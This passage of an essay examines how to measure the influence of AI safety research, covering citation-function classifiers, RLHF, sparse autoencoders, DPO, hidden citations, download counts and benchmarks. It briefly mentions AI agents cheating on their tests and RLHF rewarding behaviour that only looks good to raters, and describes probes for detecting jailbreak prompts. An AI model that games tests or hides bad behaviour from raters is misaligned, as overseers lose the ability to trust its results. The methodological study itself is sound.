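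These replies explain why safety researchers skip conferences and hire their friends. They answer the complaint about rediscovery less convincingly, since searching for earlier work takes hours rather than months and could save a team from repeating it. A better defence would be that some rediscovery happens in every fast-growing field, and that the NLP researchers haven't shown it is more common in AI safety. As far as Transformer reports, they base their complaint on experience and examples.

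The NLP researchers accuse interpretability newcomers of failing to read outside work. Reference lists could help to settle this, but the share of citations a group receives from itself can't. Suppose a group's papers receive 1,000 citations, 600 of them from the group, and contain 2,000 references to relevant work. The group supplies 60% of the citations it receives, but only 30% of its references (600 of 2,000) are to its own papers. Such a group reads widely but has few outside readers.

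Popularity matters here, because a group with excellent papers should cite them often, as everyone else does. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) corrects for this when it compares teams from companies with teams from universities. It takes the probability that a company team cites company papers and subtracts the probability that any team does. It then subtracts the equivalent difference for university papers:

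$$[P(I \mid I) - P(I)] - [P(A \mid I) - P(A)]$$

In this formula, I stands for industry, A for academia, and P(A | I) is the probability that an industry paper cites an academic one. A large positive value means that company teams cite company papers more than those papers' general popularity would explain.

The same figure is also needed for other groups. Gnewuch and Ruas call industry-funded AI research insular because it cited industry-funded papers about 2% more than papers with other kinds of funding did on average. But papers with public or non-profit funding, and papers with no funding, favoured their own kind even more. For interpretability, one could compare how often newcomers and NLP researchers cite each other's earlier work in papers on the same topics. If both mostly cite their own group, the NLP researchers' complaint would also apply to them.

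Rediscovery can also inflate the apparent influence of safety research. If a safety researcher gives an existing method a new name and later authors cite only the new paper, that paper collects citations for an idea the field already had. Even a perfect correction for self-citation would not remove the citations from outside the community.

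## Reading citing papers to see what each citation does

A citation index can show that someone outside the safety community cited a safety paper, but not how they used it. A paper that extends the safety paper's method and one that only mentions it in passing each add one to the count, so someone has to read the text around the citation to tell them apart.

Researchers who study citations call the job a citation does in the text its function. Their schemes for classifying functions have ranged from two classes to 35, but most include some version of the five below. The example sentences are invented, and CITE stands for a reference to a made-up paper on AI agents that cheat on their tests.

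| Function | Invented sentence |
|---|---|
| Background | AI agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task (CITE). |
| Use | We ran our agents in the test environment from CITE. |
| Extension | We adapted the cheating detector in CITE to agents that browse the web. |
| Comparison | Our detector caught 81% of the cheating, compared with 74% for CITE. |
| Criticism | When we repeated the experiment in CITE with clearer instructions, the agents stopped cheating. |

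Use and extension are the best evidence of field influence, because the citing researchers did something that depended on the paper. A comparison is harder to interpret, since authors often include one mainly because reviewers expect it. Criticism also shows influence, and a serious refutation should count for more than a mention made out of courtesy, because a team that spends a year trying to refute a claim has chosen its research topic in response to that claim.

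### Labelling citations by hand and by machine

Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015), in *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, started with 20,527 papers on language processing, which had 106,509 citations between them. An expert labelled 465 pairs of citing and cited papers as related work, comparison, use or extension. The researchers called use and extension "important" and the other two "incidental". Only 14.6% of the pairs, about 68, were important.

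A second expert labelled some of the same pairs, to check that the classes meant the same thing to different people. The two agreed on 83.6% of the four-way labels and 93.9% of the two-way labels. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because most citations are incidental. Two people who each called 14.6% of citations important at random would still agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

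$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.939 - 0.751}{1 - 0.751} \approx 0.76$$

Here the first p is the observed agreement and the second is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 0.76 is based on the assumption that the pairs both experts labelled had the usual share of important citations, but it suggests that the experts could make this distinction fairly reliably.

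Valenzuela's team then trained a classifier on the labelled pairs. Its inputs included how often the citing paper mentioned the cited one, in which sections, and whether it did so near phrases such as "we follow". The team tested it on each pair in turn after training it on all the others. At their preferred setting, it found 90% of the important citations (its recall), and 65% of the citations it flagged were important (its precision). If 146 of 1,000 citations were important, it would flag about 202, of which 131 would be important and 71 would not.

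Finer distinctions between citations are harder to make. *Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames* (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) used six classes: background, motivation, use, extension, comparison or contrast, and future work. It had no class for criticism because earlier studies had found open criticism to be rare and often mixed with praise. Two trained people labelled every citation and then settled their disagreements. Of the 1,969 labelled citations, 1,021 were background, 365 were uses and only 73 were extensions. These counts don't show how common each class normally is, because the team had searched for extra examples of the rarer ones.

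They scored their classifier by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The average over the six classes was 0.53, compared with 0.41 for the best earlier system they tested and 0.09 for labelling everything as background. The classifier was an improvement, but still not one to rely on for a single paper. Many of its errors came from sentences that make sense only in context. In one example, the citing sentence describes ImageNet, a large image database, as if for background. The previous sentence shows that the authors built their own dataset from ImageNet, so the right label is "use".

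Jurgens and colleagues applied the classifier to 134,127 citations from almost forty years of language processing research, a scale at which individual errors matter less. They found that when the field's main conferences stopped limiting the space for references around 2010, authors responded by adding proportionally more background citations. A safety paper could gain citations from a change like that without influencing anyone new.

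### Asking the authors instead

An outside expert can judge a citation only by what the citing authors chose to write. Zhu, Turney and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring academic influence*, therefore asked authors to pick out the key references in their own papers. They counted a reference as influential if it had inspired an idea, method, experiment or research problem at the core of the citing paper. This definition is much closer to influence on the field than "used or extended" is.

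Authors aren't perfect judges either. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they might credit a paper because it is famous, forget one that shaped their thinking, or refuse to credit a rival. Valenzuela's team preferred experts, whom they considered unbiased. For a safety paper, the citing authors' answers seem more useful, because much of what one wants to know, such as whether they would have chosen the same topic without it, isn't in the text. But asking them is slow, and nobody could do it for every citation in a field.

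Although the two teams labelled citations differently, both found that the number of times a paper mentions a reference is among the best clues to its influence. Zhu's team used this to build a version of the h-index that weights each citation by the number of mentions. It was better than the ordinary h-index at identifying Fellows of the Association for Computational Linguistics, who are chosen as leading researchers in language processing. This tests reputation rather than influence on particular papers, but counting mentions is easy and probably worth doing.

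The share of substantive citations varies with the definition. Zhu and colleagues describe a 1975 study that classified 40% of the references in physics papers as perfunctory. They also describe a 2006 study of language processing papers, in which 62.7% of references had no specific function and 18.9% supplied something essential, such as a tool or a starting point. Neither study examined safety research, but they make it unlikely that most of a typical paper's citations come from work that depends on it.

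### Semantic Scholar's "highly influential" label

Semantic Scholar marks some citations as "highly influential". According to its *Our Product* page, a machine learning model identifies citations where the cited work had a significant impact on the citing work, based on the number of mentions and the text around them. For the method, the University of Bolton's *citation features* guide refers readers to the paper by Valenzuela and colleagues, two of whom worked at the institute that built Semantic Scholar.

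That paper tested the method against the 465 expert-labelled pairs, all from language processing. The website now covers many other fields, and its current model may differ from the 2015 one. *Evaluating Research Impact Based on Semantic Scholar Highly Influential Citations* (Dardas, Sallam and colleagues, 2023) compared the label with total citations and with Altmetric scores, which track attention in places such as news and social media. According to its subtitle, the search for refined measures "remains illusive". Even a close match with either measure wouldn't have validated the label, since neither records how the citing authors used a paper.

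Valenzuela's team chose a setting with high recall because they were building a search engine. A reader looking for follow-up work loses little by skimming an irrelevant paper, but someone measuring influence would wrongly count that paper as influenced. Mistakes make up a larger share of the flagged citations when important citations are rare. In the example of 1,000 citations, the classifier wrongly flagged 71 of 854 incidental ones, or 8.3%. Suppose another paper also has 1,000 citations but only 50 are important. With the same error rates, the classifier would flag 45 of those and about 79 incidental ones, so nearly two thirds of the flagged citations would be mistakes.

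The label may also favour self-citations. Valenzuela and colleagues included shared authorship as one of the clues because people often extend their own work. An analyst interested in wider influence should remove self-citations before using the label. The label also depends on access to the citing paper's full text, according to a copy of Semantic Scholar's help page, *What are Highly Influential Citations?*, so some influential citations will go unmarked.

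### Language models as readers

Since 2025, several teams have used large language models to classify citations, but bigger models haven't always done better. *Adapting Pretrained Language Models for Citation Classification via Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes earlier attempts in which GPT-4, given only instructions, did worse than much smaller models trained on labelled citations. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, by contrast, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) got their best results by giving GPT-4.1-mini three sentences and no examples. This worked better than small classifiers, rules based on a citation's position and prompts containing the whole paper. However, they used a newer model and their own classes, which the existing small classifiers hadn't been trained to recognise.

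Trišović's team estimated how many scientific papers use foundation models, which are large pretrained systems that people can adapt to many tasks. They collected about 1.4 million passages from 522,248 papers that cite such models. They prompted GPT-4.1-mini to answer as if it were the author and say whether it had only referred to the cited model, used it unchanged or trained it further. Over five years, counting citations overestimated adoption by 160%, which means only about 38% of the citing papers had used or customised a model they cited. The true share may be a little higher, because the team deliberately corrected for errors in a way that would underestimate adoption. But people release foundation models to be used, so the share for an average safety paper could well be lower.

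The corrections mattered a lot. On passages that a person had labelled as background, GPT-4.1-mini wrongly reported use or customisation 4.6% of the time. The team counted a paper as an adopter if even one of its passages got such a label, so the errors accumulated. If errors are independent, the chance that a paper with n background passages becomes a false adopter is

$$1 - (1 - 0.046)^n,$$

which is 4.6% for one passage and 38% for ten. Without any correction, the labels would have overestimated adoption by 22% and customisation by 124%. A newer model might make fewer mistakes, but with ten passages an error rate of just 1% would still produce false adopters nearly 10% of the time. Anyone who uses a language model to classify citations of a safety paper should check a sample by hand and correct the totals, particularly if the citing papers mention it often.

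Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, sorted citations by whether they support, contrast with or merely mention the cited work. They took 1,746 papers from the 2025 language processing conferences and used a language model to label about 64,000 citing passages. The labels were 21% supporting, 19% contrasting and 60% mere mentions. "Contrasting" includes competing methods that the citing authors claim to beat, so outright criticism must be rarer than 19%. On a test of 90 sentences, the model's labels matched the majority of three human labellers 73% of the time, with a kappa of 0.60. A second language model's labels matched only 60% of the time, so the choice of model can noticeably change the result.

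Approval is also a poor measure of influence, partly because researchers are more likely to approve of their own and their collaborators' work. Liu's team found that 9.8% of supporting citations were to work by the citing authors or their direct co-authors, compared with 7.3% of contrasting citations, although the team could trace these connections for only about a quarter of citations.

They mainly wanted to know what happens when language models write the citations. They removed each citing sentence and asked six models to fill the gap with a new sentence and real references. The share of contrasting citations fell to between 11% and 17%, and the models often replaced a contrasting citation with another kind. For some kinds of citation, the models also chose papers that had been cited several times as often as the original references. Authors who write with a model will usually edit its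 sentences, so published papers have probably changed less than this.

### How people cite *Concrete Problems*

The rounded figure of 5,000 Google Scholar citations for *Concrete Problems* comes from a reader's comment on the 2026 map of safety co-authors, and there seems to be no published analysis of how the citing papers use it. If Valenzuela's figure of 14.6% held, about 730 of them would use or extend it, but that figure is hard to apply here because researchers can't adopt a list of open problems as they would a parser or a dataset.

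If *Concrete Problems* had much influence, that should show up in Jurgens's motivation class. *SemanticCite* (2025), which adapts the same scheme, defines motivation citations as citations of work that directly inspired the research problem or was the main motivation for the study. None of Valenzuela's four classes covers these. A paper that took up reward hacking because of *Concrete Problems* might therefore count as an incidental citation, and Semantic Scholar's label could miss it for the same reason. Motivation citations are also hard to classify automatically. Jurgens and colleagues had only 98 examples, even after searching for more.

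Four documents, picked for convenience rather than at random, give some idea of the difficulties:

| Document | What it does with *Concrete Problems* | Function |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* | Compares three of its problems with real cases and looks for what the scheme leaves out | Extension and criticism |
| *AI Alignment*, a survey | Includes it in the reference list | Unknown without the citing sentence |
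| The Scopus study by Azmi and colleagues | Cites it in the text but omits it from the reference list | Unknown without the citing sentence |
| The essay *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* | Gives it as an example of how people used the term "AI safety" | Background |

*Revisited* clearly builds on the original, but it fits two classes, and many classifiers allow only one. The prompt in *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025), for example, requires exactly one class per citation. The essay treats the paper as a piece of history, which matters to the essay's argument but doesn't show that the paper changed anyone's research. We can't draw conclusions about the other 5,000 or so from these four.

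A random sample would be more informative, and it needn't be large. Suppose that someone reads 200 citing papers and finds that 30 of them, or 15%, use, extend, seriously criticise or take their problem from *Concrete Problems*. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 0.05,$$

so the true share is probably between 10% and 20%, or 500 to 1,000 of the 5,000 papers. Because of Google Scholar's limit on search results, the sample would have to come from a more open index, which may miss some of the citing papers.

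The hardest cases to label would be introductions that say something like "safe exploration is an important open problem" and cite *Concrete Problems*. The same sentence could come from a researcher who chose the topic after reading the list or from one who had worked on it for years and wanted a respectable reference for the first paragraph. Asking these researchers how they chose their topic, as Zhu's team might have done, would be better than debating the label.

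### Influence and pressure that the text doesn't show

Reading citations can't reveal influence that authors don't acknowledge. A researcher may learn about reward hacking from a talk or a colleague and never discover that the idea reached them through *Concrete Problems*. Others may use a method without citing its source, or cite the source once in the introduction and not again when they use the method. Trišović and colleagues say their approach misses this last case.

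The opposite error comes from citations that authors add to please reviewers. A reviewer may ask for a reference to a safety paper, sometimes their own, and the authors may add a sentence about it without changing anything else. That sentence will look like any other background citation, or like a comparison if the reviewer also asked for an extra experiment. ICLR publishes its reviews, so one could search them for requests to cite a particular paper and check whether the original submission already cited it. Outsiders can't do this for conferences that keep their reviews private. Authors can also anticipate what reviewers will want and include the reference from the start, which outsiders couldn't detect even from public reviews.

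## Later use of methods from safety papers

Method uptake, the use of a paper's method in other people's research, is usually better evidence of the paper's influence on the field than a citation, because training a model with someone else's method takes more work than citing it. Method uptake can also show influence on papers that don't cite the source.

### How to trace a method

An analyst who wants to know how far a method has spread can work through five steps.

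1. Identify the method's distinctive step, which is whatever a later paper must do to count as using it. A broad definition will include work that is older than the method, and a narrow one will exclude its later variants.
2. Search the full text of papers for that step as well as for the method's name. "We trained a reward model on these comparisons" in a methods section is a use. A name that appears only in the introduction is probably a mention.
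3. Follow code and models. Programmers often state which project they copied from, and on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, people can record which model they started with.
4. Date the first use by people who had no part in the original work, which means checking for shared authors as well as shared employers.
5. Look for independent origins by reading the original paper's own account of earlier work and searching for the same step under other names.

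### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to do things that people can recognise but can't easily specify. People pick the better of two outputs from the system, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The system then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, so people don't have to judge every attempt.

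Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari games this way. Contractors watched two clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one they preferred. The reward model predicts a total reward R for each clip, and the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

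If the reward model gives two clips equal total reward, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is 50%. If clip 1's total is higher by 1, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit people's choices. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the standard tasks, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

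The paper cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example of recent concern that AI systems will pursue goals that differ from ours. Amodei co-wrote both papers, so this is a rare case where a list of problems can be linked fairly clearly to a working method, though only within one small group.

The distinctive step is to train a neural network on people's comparisons and then use its scores as the reward. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, gives the formula above and the procedure for fitting it. It counts as a use of the method because it credits both to Christiano's team.

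Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took the same step with language models. People compared summaries of Reddit posts. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on their feedback, wrote summaries that people preferred to the original posters' own 61% of the time. A model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries managed 43%. The full reward included a penalty:

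$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the post, y is the summary and r is the reward model's score. π is the summarization model's current probability of writing y, π₀ is its probability before reinforcement learning, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty discourages the model from writing summaries so unusual that the reward model's scores are no longer reliable.

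*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied the method to many kinds of requests, most of which people had sent to OpenAI's models. People preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The paper credits the method to the 2017 and 2020 papers.

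| Paper | What people compared | Amount of feedback | Authors shared with the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Clips of robots and games | Hundreds to thousands of comparisons per task | – |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 comparisons | Christiano, Amodei |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Answers to requests | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | Christiano, Leike |

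All three papers come wholly or partly from OpenAI and share authors, so on their own they show a group developing its own idea. It is harder to say when other companies first used RLHF on language models. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post by Christiano on the Alignment Forum, said that before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, no other lab focused on capabilities had its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which many former OpenAI employees had joined. Anthropic's work would count as the first outside use if a different employer is enough, but the date would probably be later if the people must also be different.

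RLHF spread widely after ChatGPT. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the models that benefited from it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as the main method for teaching models human preferences. The September 2026 version adds that RLHF is now "just one piece of post-training", the work that turns a raw language model into a usable product. The other pieces are training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the result.

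Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the training material but doesn't specify whether people or other AI models supplied the preferences. Companies have used both, so people may have a smaller role in RLHF than they once did, even where the rest of the procedure is still used. Even so, RLHF clearly changed how people train language models.

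It is less clear how much of this the 2017 paper caused, because the idea is older. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that they asked for feedback much as Wilson and colleagues had in 2012. An earlier system called TAMER had also learned a reward function from people. Christiano's team claimed credit for making the approach work with deep neural networks and on much harder tasks. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to a different source, research on ranking search results. If the distinctive step is defined as learning a reward from human judgements, the history starts before 2017 and Christiano's team gets less of the credit.

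### Whether the spread of RLHF made AI safer

The same training made InstructGPT both safer and more useful. In 85% of comparisons, people preferred the largest version's answers to GPT-3's. On tasks that required answers based only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% compared with 41%). When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs, but did no better on tests of bias. Paying customers also want a model that follows instructions and doesn't invent facts, so companies had good reason to adopt RLHF even if they didn't care about safety.

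Christiano defends the work in his forum post. He argues that more ambitious safety proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same components. He also thinks researchers learn more about the deeper failures of human feedback by building a working version than by arguing about it. He recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to considered it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. If he remembers correctly, the early papers influenced the field in the strict sense, because they changed what people in it believed was possible.

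Critics in the safety community reply that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. They also worry that it hides bad behaviour without removing the cause, because it rewards whatever looks good to human raters. The commenter who described the other labs thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, ChatGPT advanced AI capabilities as much as an investment of around $10 billion would have.

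Christiano disagreed about why ChatGPT succeeded. He thought the main reasons were that it was easy to use and that people hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He also thought a chatbot trained on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

He also doubted that RLHF would have gone unused without him, writing that the team behind ChatGPT would probably have done "this or something else equally good". If he is right, the early papers did less commercial harm, but they also can't be credited with all the safety research that followed. The harm and the benefit needn't cancel, because a head start of a year or two might have helped safety researchers more than it helped companies, or the reverse.

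Both sides agree that many models are trained with RLHF, so counting them can't settle the disagreement. Most people who now use RLHF may not have safety in mind. Lambert describes training on preferences as largely a matter of style, such as whether an answer is warm or blunt.

### Sparse autoencoders

The lists of numbers that a language model passes between its layers are hard to interpret, because a single number seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to rewrite each list as a combination of a few recognisable concepts. In the basic version, it turns the model's list x into a much longer list f, most of which is zeros, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

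$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the W's and b's are numbers that the SAE learns. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries of f at once. Researchers call these entries latents and hope that each will stand for one concept, such as legal language or a request for something harmful, so that they can read off what the model is representing.

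Methods related to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had been used on language models since at least 2018, but SAEs became popular after two groups, one of them at Anthropic, published promising results in 2023. Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of SAE papers, so the best evidence of growth comes from researchers who worked on them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post, calls SAEs the "hot topic" of the previous year and a half in mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal mechanisms. Researchers also produced many variants, public collections of trained SAEs and benchmarks for comparing them, which suggests that more than a few people were using the method.

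A yearly count of papers that use sparse autoencoders wouldn't be hard to make, but a search for the name alone would include unrelated papers, because machine learning researchers used the term for other purposes long before 2023. The analyst would need to count only papers that apply a sparse autoencoder to a language model's activations, and to compare the total with the number of all interpretability papers, which was also increasing.

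Early positive results had weaknesses. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes studies in which SAEs helped remove bias from a classifier or find undesirable features in a model of human preferences. Each study looked closely at a single example, and the strength of the alternatives they compared SAEs with varied. Kantamneni's team tested SAEs on probing, which is training a simple classifier to detect a property from a model's internal numbers. On average across their datasets, classifiers that used SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression in every setting they tried. They also found simple methods that could replace SAEs in other tasks where SAEs had appeared to have an advantage, such as spotting poor-quality data.

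Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in March 2025. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from different sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. An ordinary linear probe, which can use all of the model's internal numbers, was nearly perfect. A probe that used one SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new examples. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

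They then trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations, and it also did worse than one trained on the original activations. This suggests that the SAE discarded information needed for the task. The team acknowledged that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. They had used SAEs to find misleading formatting in the data, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and fixing it may have helped the linear probe.

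After these results and similar ones from other groups, the DeepMind team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but kept them as a tool they expected to remain useful for investigating puzzling behaviour. Transformer also reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work, which covers much more than SAEs.

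The two negative results aren't fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers. But neither team set out to discredit the method. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes repeatedly finding an advantage for SAEs that disappeared when they were compared with a stronger alternative, and says "we really wanted SAEs to win!"

Research on SAEs has continued in 2026, with mixed results. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its internal numbers. SAEs had previously done badly on AxBench, a steering benchmark from 2025. Both 2026 results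 could be right, because artificial data may not resemble what is inside a real language model, and success at steering doesn't show that SAEs find a model's true concepts.

SAEs influenced the field, since many researchers, including some of the critics, spent a year or more on them. But an analyst who only counted uses would see the number rise while researchers were losing confidence in SAEs. The analyst would learn more by sorting each year's papers into those that use SAEs to study something else, those that try to improve SAEs, and those that test whether SAEs work. If a method has become a standard tool, the share of papers that use it to study something else should grow.

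### When papers stop citing the source

A method can also become so familiar that people use it without citing anyone. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". For example, few physicists now cite Einstein's 1915 paper when they write about general relativity.

Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured how often papers use an idea without citing the work that introduced it. They used software to identify, from the sentences around citations, which phrases belong to each topic and which papers people normally cite for it. "Quantum discord", for example, belonged to the same topic in 1,916 of 1,919 appearances. They counted a hidden citation whenever a paper used such a phrase but cited none of the topic's founding papers.

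A study of physics papers found 343 topics with hidden citations, which are mentions of an idea that don't cite the paper that introduced it. Founding papers had an average of 0.98 hidden citations for each ordinary one, though figures for single papers are provisional. The ratio varied a lot, and was 8.8 for the 1981 paper on cosmic inflation. The chance that a mention came with a citation fell by about 20% over 20 years. It was also lower for topics mentioned more often (a correlation of −0.61), so the most discussed methods tend to lose the largest share of their citations.

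The same thing happened in computer science, even for a topic as recent as deep reinforcement learning. The arXiv data end in January 2019, before RLHF became common, so they can't be used to calculate a figure for RLHF. RLHF does fit the pattern, however, because its name works as a catchphrase and "reinforcement learning from human feedback" appears in neither the title nor the abstract of the 2017 paper. Meng and colleagues found that the catchphrase was missing from both the title and the abstract in 79% of founding papers, which suggests that other researchers usually supply the name.

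Credit can also move to a later paper. The most cited alternatives to the founding papers were often reviews, books and extensions of the original idea. For RLHF, the obvious candidate is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a language model on the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the reward with a penalty that Stiennon's team used. The model that maximises that reward satisfies

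$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving for r gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given request. That term cancels when one compares two answers. Substituting the rest into the 2017 formula gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}\right),$$

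where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). DPO adjusts the language model itself until these probabilities fit people's choices, with no reinforcement learning.

DPO fits the formula to people's comparisons, as the 2017 method does, but leaves out training a reward model and then using its scores for reinforcement learning. Whether it counts as uptake of the 2017 method depends on which of these steps is considered distinctive. Textbook writers seem to favor the fitting step, which makes DPO a direct descendant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers DPO and three similar methods in its chapter on RLHF, and Lambert gives such methods their own chapter in his book.

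Authors who use DPO may cite only the DPO paper. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 papers train models on human comparisons. If 400 cite the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, 350 cite only DPO or InstructGPT, and 250 cite nothing for the method, the 2017 paper's citation count captures 40% of its uptake on the broad definition. There seems to be no published measurement of how DPO has affected citations to the earlier papers. Something similar happened on a smaller scale to the logit lens once authors could cite the tuned lens paper instead.

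Following citations one step further can identify some of the papers that draw on a work without citing it. In nearly all of the four physics topics that Meng and colleagues examined in detail, around 60% of hidden citations came from papers that cited another work that cited a founding paper. The share was negligible for randomly chosen references, so the indirect link was meaningful. Such a link would be weaker evidence of influence for the most famous machine learning papers, because almost any paper on language models probably cites something that cites InstructGPT.

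### Stars, packages and downloads

The use of software leaves records other than citations. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, released code, models and comparison data, and other people can use any of these without writing a paper.

| Trace | What it counts | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code | Accounts that have bookmarked a project | Costs one click, and many people never run the code |
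| Dependent packages | Projects that list the software among their requirements | Includes abandoned projects and misses copied code |
| Package downloads | Requests for the installation files | Includes automated tests and copies made by other servers |
| Model and dataset downloads | Requests for certain files | Counts repeated requests and can't identify the people behind them |

Automated downloads can easily outnumber those by people. Many software projects run automated tests whenever someone changes the code, and each run may install every required package from scratch. If 40 researchers each install a package once in a month, a single project that runs its tests 20 times a day in five configurations can add 20 × 5 × 30 = 3,000 downloads. People would then account for about 1.3% of the 3,040 total. Download counts can also understate use, because a university may download a model once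 and let 50 people use the copy.

Downloads of a general-purpose library are also weak evidence that people use any one method in it. A library for training language models may offer RLHF, DPO and several alternatives, and the download count is the same whichever one people choose. Dataset downloads have the same problem, since someone might use a set of human comparisons to study how people disagree rather than to apply the paper's method. For released SAEs, it matters whether people use them to study a language model or only as a baseline for a new kind of SAE.

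Citation counts miss some uses of shared data and tools. *Quantifying the Impact of Biobanks and Cohort Studies* (2024) searched for papers that name a collection of medical data in the title, abstract or acknowledgements without citing the article that introduced it. It estimates that a biobank's scientific reach averages 13 times its citation count. Meng and colleagues also noticed that some authors cite the paper behind a tool or database without naming the tool or database in the text. A search for uses of a safety dataset should therefore look for both the dataset's name and citations of the paper that introduced it.

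Dependent packages are probably the most useful of the software traces, because an analyst can open each project and see which parts of the library it calls. To study RLHF, the analyst could take a random sample of the projects that require a training library, discard the empty and abandoned ones, and count how many fit a reward model to human comparisons. If a project belongs to a published paper, the analyst could also check the paper's reference list, to estimate how often people use the method without citing its source.

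## Later use of safety benchmarks

Safety researchers also release shared tests called benchmarks. It is usually easier to see when other people use a benchmark than when they use a method. For example, a benchmark might consist of 300 dangerous requests and a program that checks whether a model refused each one.

Benchmark papers collect citations easily, because anyone who reports a score has to name the source of the test. A researcher who tests a new model on 20 benchmarks will normally cite 20 papers and may have no particular interest in most of them. A classifier that sorts citations by function would label all 20 as "use", although running one more test often takes far less work than adopting a training method. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chose 16 papers by citation count to represent types of risk, and two of them present benchmarks, one on safe exploration and one on robustness to corrupted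 data.

### Four levels of uptake

To tell these uses apart, an analyst can sort later papers by how much they depended on the benchmark.

| Level | What the later researchers did | Where to look | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | Mentioned the benchmark | Citation index | Assuming that they ran it |
| Run | Tested at least one model on it | Results tables, including those in appendices; task lists in released code | Counting scores they copied from another paper |
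| Reported as a main result | Rested a central claim on the score | Abstract, first results table, conclusion | Counting one column out of 20 |
| Used to choose a method or design | Changed how they trained or built a system because of the score | Methods section; comparisons of alternative designs; scripts that pick the best version of a model | Assuming that a good final score guided the work |

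Evaluation software makes the second level harder to interpret. Packages such as Stanford's HELM bundle dozens of benchmarks, so a researcher who runs the whole bundle also runs benchmarks that only the package's maintainers chose. The analyst should check whether the researcher's code specifies a benchmark by name, because the package's download counts don't show which benchmarks researchers chose.

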